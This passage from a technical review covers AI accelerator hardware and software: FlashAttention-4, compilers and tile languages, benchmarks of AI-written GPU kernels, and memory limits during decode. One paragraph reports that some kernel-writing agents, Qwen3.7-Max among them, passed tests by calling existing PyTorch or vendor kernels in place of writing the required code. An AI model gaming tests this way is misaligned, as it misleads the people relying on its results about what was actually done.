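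Even 2:4 sparsity has had little practical effect. Nvidia's headline figures include the doubling in speed, but SemiAnalysis writes that no one uses the feature. Developers have to make a model fit the pattern, and they can get a similar speedup from a shorter number format.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Dally's 2023 talk divides a decade of progress in single-chip inference speed among these techniques. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the comparison to the B200, in which two large pieces of silicon, called dies, work as one chip.

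| Source of the gain | 2012 to 2023 | 2012 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2:4 sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies per chip | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The products match the peak rates on Dally's charts, which rise from 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion in 2023 and 20,000 trillion in 2024. But the operations differ, because the 2012 chip works with 32-bit numbers, the 2023 chip with 8-bit numbers and the 2024 chip, the B200, with 4-bit numbers. Without sparsity, the gains since 2012 are about 500-fold by 2023 and 2,500-fold by 2024. Chips also use more power than before, and Dally estimates that energy efficiency had improved 1,250-fold by 2024.

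The gain was much smaller for programs that can't use the new formats and instructions. The H100's ordinary units perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, only 17 times as many as the 2012 chip. Over that decade, the speedup for a method that works with 8-bit matrix multiplication was about 30 times as large as for one that needs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, even without counting sparsity. Hooker expected specialized chips to widen this gap. The neglected methods now have to be far more efficient in other ways to compete, though this doesn't show that they would have been better.

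### FlashAttention-4 and the cost of exponentials

Specialized hardware can also limit transformers. Attention multiplies a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and multiplies the weights by a matrix of values. Softmax needs an exponential for every score, and the matrix units can't compute exponentials. GPUs compute them in a separate unit, which did not get faster between the H100 and the B200, while the matrix units doubled their throughput per cycle.

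*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of this on a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys, each 128 numbers long, on one of the B200's 148 processing blocks.

| Work in the forward pass | Amount | Rate per cycle | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 16.8 million operations | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Exponentials | 32,768 | 16 | 2,048 |
| Reads from on-chip shared memory | 196,608 bytes | 128 bytes | 1,536 |

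On the B200, the exponentials take as long as the matrix operations, even though there are 512 matrix operations for every exponential. Each kind of work takes 2,048 cycles, so doing one after the other would take 4,096 cycles and leave the matrix units idle half the time. On the H100, the matrix work alone would take 4,096 cycles, twice as long as the exponentials.

Zadouri and colleagues therefore overlap the matrix multiplications with the exponentials, as FlashAttention-3 already did. They split the tile into two halves of 128 queries each, and while the matrix units work on one half, the exponential unit works on the other. With perfect overlap, the tile would take 2,048 cycles. In practice it takes longer, because softmax needs other arithmetic too and each step depends on the one before it.

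They also move some of the exponentials to other circuits. The kernel works with powers of two, and splits each exponent into a whole number and a fraction between 0 and 1. For example:

2^(−1.7) = 2^(−2) × 2^(0.3) ≈ 0.25 × 1.231 ≈ 0.308

The whole-number part only changes the exponent bits of the result, so the integer units can handle it directly. For the fractional part, the kernel evaluates a cubic polynomial using the GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add units, not its matrix units. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 0.009 percent, while rounding to BF16 can cause an error of 0.39 percent, so the approximation hardly affects the final result.

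The kernel computes only 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials this way because the method uses extra registers. Computing 25 percent this way would cut the exponential unit's work from 2,048 to 1,536 cycles.

FlashAttention-4 also removes some of the work around the exponentials. To avoid very large numbers, softmax subtracts the highest score so far from every score. The kernel normally has to rescale its accumulated results whenever a higher score appears. FlashAttention-4 rescales them only when the correction would exceed a factor of 256, and the final division cancels the effect of any corrections it skipped.

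The finished kernel reached 1.61 PFLOP/s on a B200, or 71 percent of the chip's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's library, and later versions reached similar speeds after adopting many of the same techniques. In the backward pass, which training also needs, shared memory was the main limit, because its traffic took 3,328 cycles and the matrix work took 2,560. Zadouri and colleagues cut the traffic to 2,688 cycles by having two processing blocks cooperate on each multiplication, so that each loads only half of one matrix.

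Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, stopped using the exponential unit for individual scores when every token attends to every other. They built approximate BF16 exponentials directly with ordinary arithmetic. In one profile, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of 2,125 cycles, leaving almost no idle time. The forward pass ran 13 percent faster than FlashAttention-4's. But most language models use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier ones, and there the new forward pass was 1.5 percent slower.

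Nvidia has also made exponentials faster in hardware. Blackwell Ultra, the chip version in the B300, computes 32 exponentials per cycle instead of 16, which cuts the tile's exponential work to 1,024 cycles. Nvidia reports about 35 percent more throughput for the forward pass in FP8. According to Nvidia's figures in *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (Hu, 2026), Rubin computes exponentials at twice Blackwell's rate for 32-bit numbers and four times its rate for 16-bit numbers. Rubin's matrix units also do twice as much per cycle, so exponentials catch up with the matrix work only if the software computes them in 16 bits.

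The gains are smaller for a whole model because attention and similar functions are only part of the work. When Hu applied short polynomials to four other uses of such functions, complete training steps became 0.3 to 8 percent faster.

Shorter formats bring the same problem back. FP4 can make matrix multiplication about four times as fast as BF16, which would cut the tile's matrix work to roughly 512 cycles but leave the exponentials at 2,048. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), Hu avoids most of the exponentials. FP4 rounds each attention weight to one of only eight values, and a simple linear formula can usually pick the right one from the score. The forward pass ran up to 2.13 times as fast as in BF16. In training, every run that used MXFP4 for the attention weights and the values diverged, meaning that the model stopped learning properly, so Hu kept both in FP8. A complete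 training update of a model with eight billion weights became at most 1.14 times as fast.

### Does a faster way to multiply matrices help?

A better method for multiplying matrices might also reduce the work chips do. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that two 2-by-2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts. Applying this repeatedly to smaller blocks lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can go lower, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

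The exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices and leaves out any constant factor. At n = 8,192, n^2.25 is about 860 times smaller than n³. But if the new method's constant factor were, for illustration, a million times larger, the usual method would still be over 1,000 times faster. The two would be equally fast at n = 100 million, where one BF16 matrix takes up 20 petabytes.

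The exponent of matrix multiplication depends only on the number of multiplications. "The additions sort of disappear," the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta, but they still take time on an accelerator. Strassen's method uses seven block multiplications instead of eight but needs 14 more block additions. These additions run outside the matrix units and do little arithmetic for each byte moved.

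Matrix units use the standard multiplication algorithm on fixed-size blocks, which are far too small to benefit from algorithms that scale better with matrix size. Software can still apply a step of Strassen's algorithm to large matrices and send the smaller blocks to the existing units, but each step saves at most 12.5 percent of the multiplications.

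## Do programming languages, compilers and frameworks hold back new ideas?

A fast instruction helps a new model only if some kernel uses it. Most AI researchers never write kernels. They combine operations that PyTorch or JAX already offers, and specialists have spent years tuning the kernels for the most common operations. An idea that needs an unusual operation therefore starts at a disadvantage, even on a chip that could run that operation quickly.

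### Capsule networks and fixed kernels

Two Google researchers ran into this problem with capsule networks, and Barham and Isard (2019) argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that it was slowing research in general. In an ordinary convolutional network, each unit outputs one number, such as how strongly an edge appears at one spot. A capsule outputs a vector or a small matrix, often 4 by 4, which can also describe the position and orientation of what it detects. A convolutional capsule layer therefore multiplies many small matrices where an ordinary convolution multiplies single numbers.

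Ordinary processors handled this computation reasonably efficiently, but accelerators did not, because their libraries had no kernel for it. Barham and Isard could generate one with compiler tools such as Tensor Comprehensions, but these tools were unreliable. In a test on a standard convolution, the generated code was still eight times too slow after an hour of searching. Tensor Comprehensions once beat a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes, but a complete model can need many kernels.

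The easiest and fastest way to build the capsule layer was to combine operations the frameworks already had. But each existing kernel accepts data only in certain arrangements, so the program had to copy, rearrange and store about 100 times as much data as the computation needed. For example, a program that copies out every overlapping 3-by-3 patch of an image stores most values nine times. The chip therefore spent its time moving data, although the layer needed only a modest amount of arithmetic.

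According to Barham and Isard, fixed kernels also hold back programming languages. They wanted to label the dimensions of an array with names like "height" or "channel" instead of numbers, which would make programs easier to read and reuse. But a language with named dimensions is hard to connect to kernels that expect dimensions in a fixed order, and compiler developers have little reason to support named dimensions while no popular language uses them.

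As a remedy, they proposed a language in which researchers could write kernels as ordinary code. The compiler would treat a program as a set of loops with no fixed data layout, and choose the layouts for the whole program together. It would produce adequate code quickly, and after a longer search, code that ran close to the chip's peak performance.

Capsule networks are weaker evidence that the software stack held back a good idea. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) replaced some of the standard kernels with generated ones and trained 2.2 times faster, a useful but not decisive gain. The design itself is also computationally demanding. *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Capsule Networks* attributes much of this demand to routing, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts how much each capsule contributes to the capsules in the next layer.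 Each round depends on the one before, so no compiler can run the rounds in parallel.

### Moving a program to another chip

Frameworks are supposed to let the same program run on a GPU or a TPU. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested how well this worked for about 65 functions from each of three frameworks, including the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest. They ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3, and counted a function as failing if any of its tests failed to run.

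| Framework | Functions failing on the GPU | Functions failing on the TPU | Working functions slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both a GPU and a TPU, 81.4 percent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Finding the sorted order of a list took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, while a convolution took only about 1.5 times as long on the TPU. Popular functions did no better, and 46 percent of PyTorch's top 20 failed on the TPU.

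Real training would probably slow down less than these tests suggest. The tests finish in a fraction of a second, so one-time delays, such as recompiling a function for each new input size, take up a much larger share of the time than they would in a run lasting weeks. The software also dates from 2022 and early 2023. When functions failed to run, the most common cause was that nobody had written the kernel. The same TPU ran 97 percent of the functions in JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, so most of PyTorch's failures on the TPU came from gaps in software rather than limits of the chip.

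Chips, like models, can fail because the software they need is missing. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) gives the example of EPIC, a 1990s processor design that relied on the compiler to find instructions that could run in parallel. EPIC failed commercially in part because compilers weren't good enough at this and because its new instruction set broke compatibility with existing x86 software.

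### From threads to tiles

Programmers have traditionally written GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. To multiply two matrices, a CUDA programmer decides which thread loads which numbers, where to put them in the chip's fast memory, and when threads must wait for one another. Triton, a language that Philippe Tillet and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets programmers work with tiles of a matrix. A line such as `acc = tl.dot(a, b, acc)` multiplies two tiles and adds the product to a running total, and the compiler divides the work among the threads. Helion, TileLang and Nvidia's cuTile take a similar approach.

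Tile languages provide part of what Barham and Isard wanted, because a researcher can write a new operation in Python-like code and get a reasonably fast kernel. They are also less tied to GPUs. Meta's MTIA chip, for example, has a grid of 64 processing elements instead of GPU threads, and *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Triton that assigns tiles to those elements. Kernel code still has to account for some hardware differences, such as MTIA's requirement that every memory access start at a multiple of 32 bytes.

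Programmers who use tile languages give up control over the schedule. In the fastest GPU kernels, such as FlashAttention-4, separate groups of threads load tiles, start matrix multiplications and process the results. Each group waits for signals, called barriers, that a tile is ready to read or a piece of memory is free to reuse. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tile languages hide these choices, so a programmer who knows a better schedule than the compiler's cannot express it. CuTe, a lower-level language from Nvidia, gives programmers this control, but they must use a difficult notation to describe where every number sits in memory. Gluon, which is built on Triton's compiler, is a compromise between tile languages and CuTe.

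### AI-written kernels for a new chip

Writing kernels takes expertise that few people have, but testing them is easy to automate, so the work is well suited to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that writes a kernel, runs it, reads the errors and timings, and tries again.

Hammond and colleagues used agents to fill in missing PyTorch operations for MTIA. Their system, TritorX, gave open-weight models the documentation for each operation and three example kernels, but no manual for the chip. The models learned the chip's peculiarities from error messages. After several runs, the system had working kernels for 481 of 568 operations (84.7 percent), and these passed more than 20,000 tests in total. The 568 exclude some operations that MTIA can't support, such as those on complex numbers. A run used 200 chips and finished 95 percent of its work in two hours.

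A new chip can therefore get most of its PyTorch support in days. TritorX even produced working kernels for 73.1 percent of the operations on a simulation of a chip that Meta had not yet built, and the chip's designers learned early from the failures that features were missing. But Hammond and colleagues tried only to make the kernels correct, not fast.

### AI-written kernels against expert ones

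Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (May 2025) reported in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* that AI-written kernels matched the speed of PyTorch's at multiplying 32-bit matrices and were 4.8 times as fast at one normalization step. The tests used one fixed input size per kernel and allowed less precise arithmetic than PyTorch used.

*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) sets a harder standard, using 26 operations, including forms of attention and mixture-of-experts layers, for which experts had found a cleverer method than the obvious one. Five models wrote Triton kernels for Nvidia's B200, once from the task description alone and once with the experts' design explained in words. The models never saw the experts' code.

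| Model | Correct without hints (of 26) | Speed without hints, relative to experts | Correct with hints (of 26) | Speed with hints, relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 26 | 115% | 26 | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 59% | 26 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26 | 56% | 26 | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 51% | 25 | 58% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22 | 50% | 25 | 59% |

The speeds are averages that include a penalty for failed tasks. On the same scale, straightforward PyTorch code reached 2.4 percent of the experts' speed. For operations like these, a researcher's code would have run about 42 times slower without an expert kernel, and GPT-6-Astra eliminated that entire slowdown without help. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could tune their kernels to the benchmark's 85 cases, while the experts' kernels come from libraries that have to work for many input sizes.

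The models' gains from hints show what they lacked. One task comes from Muon, a method for updating weights in training, and applies five steps to a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers. The obvious program multiplies this large matrix twice in each step, or ten times in all. The expert method first works out the combined effect of several steps on smaller square matrices, and needs only four large multiplications. GPT-6-Astra gained most from hints about algorithms like this one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Sol also gained a lot from advice on low-level GPU techniques.

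Other results from 2026 support this. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes entries to a kernel-writing contest that beat the supplied kernels by factors of 1.12 to 29.68, though agents with expert direction did better than agents on their own. According to Data Science Dojo, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 made kernels for deep learning models 2.5 times faster. Companies have also begun to sell the technique. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that Together AI launched a service in November whose agents rewrite kernels, producing up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. An engineer must approve each change before customers use it.

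### How close are these kernels to the hardware's peak?

A kernel can be correct and much faster than PyTorch but still use only a small part of the chip's capacity. KernelBench, a widely used set of test problems, includes a group in which each problem combines several operations. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports that its agents solved 99 percent of this group on an H100, with kernels that typically ran 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch. But *SOLAR* (2026) estimates that PyTorch takes about 21.6 times the minimum time the hardware allows on these problems, so most of the possible gain probably remained.

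The gap was wider on an unfamiliar chip. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six agents write kernels for 30 operations from Alibaba's data centres, to run on a non-Nvidia accelerator. The agents had to use FlyDSL, a language that hardly appears in their training data. Claude Opus 4.7 got 92 percent of the cases right, but its kernels reached only 5.9 percent of the roofline limit, weighted by how much time each operation takes in production. GPT-5.5, the best model on this measure, reached 10.7 percent.

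The models came much closer to the limit on memory-bound operations than on compute-bound ones. Claude Opus 4.7 typically reached 21 percent on the first kind and 0.9 percent on the second, because keeping matrix units busy takes much more careful scheduling than keeping memory busy. Alibaba's existing kernels seem to have been far from the limit too, since Claude Opus 4.7's kernels ran 99 percent as fast on the median operation. All six models are older than GPT-6-Astra, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

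Some agents also passed tests without doing the work. Qwen3.7-Max got 84.8 percent of its answers right, but only 43.8 percent of the running time was spent in FlyDSL code. For the rest, it often called PyTorch or the chip manufacturer's existing kernels. TritorX blocks this by checking the code for forbidden calls.

Nvidia's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) measures how close a kernel comes to the hardware limit. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. In March, Nvidia's agent had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63 percent of the gap between the baseline and the limit. By November, Dumoulin (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, had correct kernels for all 235 problems and held first place in three of the benchmark's public rankings. These kernels were 4.4 times as fast as the reference baseline.

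Even the speed limit used to score kernels depends on the algorithm. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates it from the operations in the PyTorch program, but a better algorithm can need fewer operations. When Li and colleagues applied the same scoring to the Muon optimizer, kernels from three of their models ran faster than the calculated limit.

### Changing the compiler along with the kernel

Ye and colleagues at Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University tried to give agents the control that tile languages hide without the difficulty of CUDA. In their system, CAKE, the agent writes a schedule that names each group of threads, each piece of memory and each barrier. A checker looks for errors before the program runs and reports which part is at fault, where CUDA might crash or hang. With human approval, agents add a rule to the checker when a mistake keeps recurring, and extend the language when a kernel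 needs something it lacks.

They tested this on k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, using the same model and budget for CAKE and CUDA. Over three runs each, the median CAKE kernel was 1.14 times as fast as a tuned Triton kernel, and the median CUDA kernel was 0.93 times as fast. The best CUDA run reached 1.15 times, so CAKE's main advantage may be that it produces fast kernels more reliably.

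Kimi Delta Attention, a recent alternative to standard attention, is a more direct test for new ideas. CAKE's agents wrote a prefill kernel for it that was 2.05 times as fast as the official one, without seeing the official kernel's code. Their kernel gave correct results in a complete system serving Kimi-K3. A new design can now get a highly tuned kernel much sooner than the transformer's early rivals did, so comparisons between designs should depend less on how much engineering each has received.

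Agents still need a correct program to start from and a reliable way to test the result. Dumoulin ran more than 1,000 agents at once and found that the need for accurate timing measurements, not the number of agents, limited the search. The CAKE runs on k-means took a median of 1.9 hours for a single input size. That is acceptable for a model that will train for weeks but slow for a researcher who wants to try ten variations in an afternoon. For such early experiments, researchers still depend on how well an ordinary compiler handles operations that nobody has tuned.

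## Is memory the limit when models are used?

Even a perfect kernel can't run faster than its data arrives, and during decode the matrix units spend most of their time waiting for data. In a January 2026 paper on this problem, Ma and Patterson called the standard AI chip, a large die full of arithmetic units with several stacks of HBM beside it, a poor match for decode. They recommended that researchers work on memory and network delays instead of arithmetic.

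### Why decode needs memory more than arithmetic

Most of the recent changes in language models increase the amount of data that hardware must store and read during decode. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token, but memory has to hold all of them. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and long documents, images and video enlarge the KV cache. Diffusion, which generates all the tokens together and then refines them, is the only trend Ma and Patterson list that mainly needs more arithmetic.

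The second part of the argument is about delay. A training run can take weeks, but a person using a chatbot expects a reply in seconds. Spreading a model over several chips adds to the delay because the chips have to exchange messages at every step.

Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. By Ma and Patterson's figures, Nvidia's GPUs had about a fifth as much bandwidth relative to their 64-bit arithmetic speed in 2022 as in 2012. The gap is wider for the shorter number formats that AI chips use. By Dally's figures, peak speed without sparsity rose about 500-fold from 2012 to 2023, while the move from four-byte to one-byte numbers let the same bandwidth carry only four times as many numbers.

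HBM is already the fastest memory that chip makers can attach in large amounts. Each stack consists of dies of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers) joined by vertical wires. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each pin. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 pins running at 8 gigabits per second each, which gives 2,048 gigabytes per second.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Maximum capacity per stack (GB) |
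|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 |

HBM's bandwidth and capacity both grew 16-fold in 13 years, but taller stacks of denser dies are harder to make and package. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell from 2022 to 2025, by 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. Progress in DRAM itself is also slowing. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, but quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten years.

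### Why serving more users at once stops helping

Batching spreads the cost of reading the weights over many users, but not the cost of reading their separate KV caches. Patel and Singh give the size of the cache, which for each token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 516 kilobytes, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 52 gigabytes for a single user.

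A server with eight B200s has 1,536 gigabytes of HBM. The model's weights, at two bytes each, fill 810 gigabytes, which leaves room for 14 such users. The table assumes that the GPUs read memory at their full combined rate of 64 terabytes per second and lose no time to communication.

| Context per user (tokens) | Users | Data read per step (GB) | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
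|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 281 | 955 | 14.9 | 67 | 18,800 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 862 | 13.5 | 74 | 74 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 1,533 | 23.9 | 42 | 585 |
| 100,000 | 281 (would need ten times the memory) | 15,312 | 239 | 4 | 1,170 |

The server needs 281 simultaneous users to keep its matrix units busy. Its memory can hold that many when contexts are short but only 14 when they are long, and arithmetic then takes only about 5 percent of the time in each step. More memory would help up to a point, but reading one user's long-context cache takes 0.8 milliseconds per token, so the server could never produce more than about 1,240 tokens per second in total, however many users shared the weights.

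This model's cache is fairly small because 16 attention heads share each stored key and value. Many newer models compress the cache further. The original GPT-3's heads did not share keys and values, and Patel and Singh calculate that its cache for a 128,000-token text would have taken 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for its weights.

### Flash memory beside the chip

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, stores much more data per die than DRAM. High-bandwidth flash (HBF), which SanDisk proposed in 2025, stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM and reads from many parts of the stack at once. Ma and Patterson compare a projected HBF stack with a mid-range HBM4 stack.

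| | HBF | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (GB) | 512 | 48 |
| Read bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Power (watts) | Under 80 | 40 |
| Delay before data arrives | Microseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest efficient read (bytes) | 4,096 | 32 |

The delay is tolerable for weights, since the chip uses them in a known order and can request them early. Wear is a bigger problem because every write damages a flash cell slightly. A cell can take about 100,000 writes if it stores one bit but only about 3,000 if it stores three. Ma and Patterson would therefore use HBF for weights and for text that seldom changes, such as a company's code, and leave the KV cache in DRAM. A model that fits on fewer chips also loses less time to sending messages between them.

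No high-bandwidth flash (HBF) system is on the market yet, so the 2026 studies all rely on simulation. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulated GPUs with seven or all eight of their HBM stacks replaced by flash, which stored both the weights and the KV cache. Llama 3 405B, which needed at least four GPUs with HBM alone, ran on one GPU with flash, and that GPU usually served more users than each GPU in an eight-GPU HBM server. But this result required flash that reads as fast as HBM. At 0.35 terabytes per second per stack, a projection from today's fastest flash, the GPUs often served fewer users than with HBM because they couldn't read the extra data in time.

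*Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that keep the most heavily used data in HBM and the rest in flash. The fastest of these finished a set of agent conversations in 21 to 87 percent less time than systems with HBM alone. For the model GLM-5.2 with long conversations, adding eight flash stacks to the usual eight HBM stacks cut the time by 84.5 percent and energy by 62.4 percent. The system could keep old conversations instead of processing them again, and larger batches got more use out of each reading of the weights. However, individual users waited longer for each token, an average of 282 milliseconds instead of 151. The smaller Qwen3-32B finished 21 percent sooner but used 16 percent more energy, because it read its whole cache for every token and flash takes more energy to read than HBM.

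*HBF Sucks?* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. When HBF replaced the solid-state drives that hold old KV caches and the software stayed the same, requests took 2 to 5.5 times as long. The flash stacks took up space next to the GPU, which halved the capacity and bandwidth of its main memory. Making the flash 3.75 times faster changed the total time by less than 1 percent. The GPU also had to copy a cache back to main memory before using it, whereas in Yu and colleagues' design the GPU could read it directly from flash. Together, the studies suggest that HBF is useful as extra memory for large models and long texts, but a poor replacement for a fast drive.

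They also differ on how long the flash would last. Son and colleagues found that storing the whole KV cache in flash would usually need far more than 100,000 writes per cell over three years. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives a lower figure because newer forms of attention store less per token. It estimates that a GPU doing decode writes 26.9 terabytes of cache a day. Spread over six 512-gigabyte stacks, that is about 9,600 writes per cell in three years, which one-bit cells could survive but three-bit cells could not. It also cites work suggesting that flash could last up to 50 times longer if it didn't have to retain data for as long.

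Scheduling also greatly affects how long the flash lasts. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the flash would have worn out in 0.99 years when the system served requests in order of arrival. They then gave priority to conversations whose cache was still on the device and kept 10 percent of memory free when admitting requests. The system overwrote fewer caches that it would soon need again, and the estimated life rose to 13.63 years. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) changes the cache itself by storing a fixed dictionary of patterns in flash and describing each token with a short code that refers to those patterns, so the dictionary never has to be rewritten.

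Heat may still keep HBF below its advertised speed. In Li and colleagues' thermal model, a stack handling write-heavy traffic reached its 80°C limit at only 202 gigabytes per second. Writing takes more energy than reading, so a stack used mostly to read model weights would run cooler.

### Moving arithmetic closer to the memory

Another way to gain bandwidth is to put processors closer to memory. Processing in memory puts small digital processors on the memory die, next to the cells, while processing near memory puts them on a separate die close by. Ma and Patterson estimate that processing in memory gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt and processing near memory gives 2 to 5 times, but they prefer processing near memory for data centres.

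Their main reason for preferring processors on a nearby die to processors inside the memory die is software. Each processor inside a memory die can reach only its own bank of about 32 to 64 megabytes, so a programmer would have to split Llama 3.1 405B into more than 12,000 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. Processors on a nearby die can work with 16 to 32 gigabytes each, which means about 25 to 50 pieces. Processors made with a process designed for DRAM are also slower and less efficient, and each one on a memory die leaves less space for memory. On phones, which run smaller models for one user, it is less clear which design is better.

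The two dies can also be stacked. In an ordinary package, data enters the processor only along its edges, while a stacked design can have connections across the whole surface. One version puts processors in the bottom die of an HBM stack, which leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts power two- to threefold. A custom stack can raise the bandwidth as well. The company d-Matrix plans to release such a chip, Raptor, in 2027, with DRAM underneath the logic. *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (Knight, 2026) quotes a d-Matrix engineer who says the chip will have ten times the bandwidth and energy efficiency of HBM, but less capacity.

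Heat is the main drawback of stacking, because a stack has less surface for cooling. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processors slowly, which decode can tolerate because it needs little arithmetic. The benefit for a whole system can also be small. Li and colleagues simulated an attention processor under each HBM stack, which cut attention time during decode by 43 percent. An equivalent processor under the flash stacks saved no time on average, because those stacks held only 15 percent of the cache. Yet choosing the HBM design over the flash design changed the median decode time by only 0.4 percent, because the system spent most of its time on other work.

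### Can a chip do without external memory?

On-chip memory, or SRAM, is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per bit. Ma and Patterson judged that chips relying on SRAM alone are insufficient. Cerebras and Groq had filled very large chips with SRAM to avoid external memory, but language models soon became too large to fit, and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

Nvidia then obtained Groq's technology in a $20 billion deal and put a new version into production. Each Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. Its bandwidth is 150 terabytes per second, nearly eight times that of a Rubin GPU. The Groq chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, while Rubin needs 15 milliseconds to read its 288 gigabytes. A Groq 3 LPX rack combines 256 of these chips.

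Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second for one user on an Nvidia rack running Google's Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token context. This was about four times the speed of the next-fastest public service, but the comparison favours Nvidia because its rack handled one request at a time, while the other services were shared among customers. Still, the speed is far beyond what a single GPU using HBM could deliver to one user. Even a Rubin GPU would take 1.6 milliseconds to read the model's 31 gigabytes of weights, which limits it to about 620 tokens per second unless it produces several tokens per reading.

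The result doesn't refute Ma and Patterson, because Gemma 4 31B is a small model. At one byte per weight, it fills 62 of the chips. A model with two trillion weights would need 4,000 chips, or 16 racks, but would fit on seven Rubin GPUs. The KV cache also takes up memory. A rack's 128 gigabytes could hold only two of the 52-gigabyte caches from the Llama example, leaving 24 gigabytes, which is far too little for that model's weights.

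Nvidia itself sells LPX as a partner for its HBM systems. Nvidia describes three ways to combine them:

- The GPUs do prefill and send the KV cache to the LPX rack, which does all of the decoding.
- The GPUs keep the cache and compute attention, while the LPX racks hold the weights of the feed-forward layers and do that part of each step.
- The LPX rack runs a small model that guesses the next few tokens, and the GPUs check the guesses with the large model.

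The second arrangement follows from the batching arithmetic. *Nvidia Inference* (jianyuh, 2026) explains that the feed-forward layers need only the current tokens and become more efficient with larger batches, while attention depends on a growing cache. A Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for about 400 of those Llama caches if the weights are stored elsewhere. The third arrangement saves bandwidth because the large model can check several tokens each time it reads its weights. However, Nvidia has published only a projection of the combined system's speed for a two-trillion-weight model.

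Memory is no longer the main limit inside an LPX rack. All 256 chips together could read Gemma's weights in less than a microsecond, but each token took about 290 microseconds. Much of the remaining time probably goes to coordination, because the chips have to exchange small pieces of data many times for every token.

### How slow serving limits what a model can do

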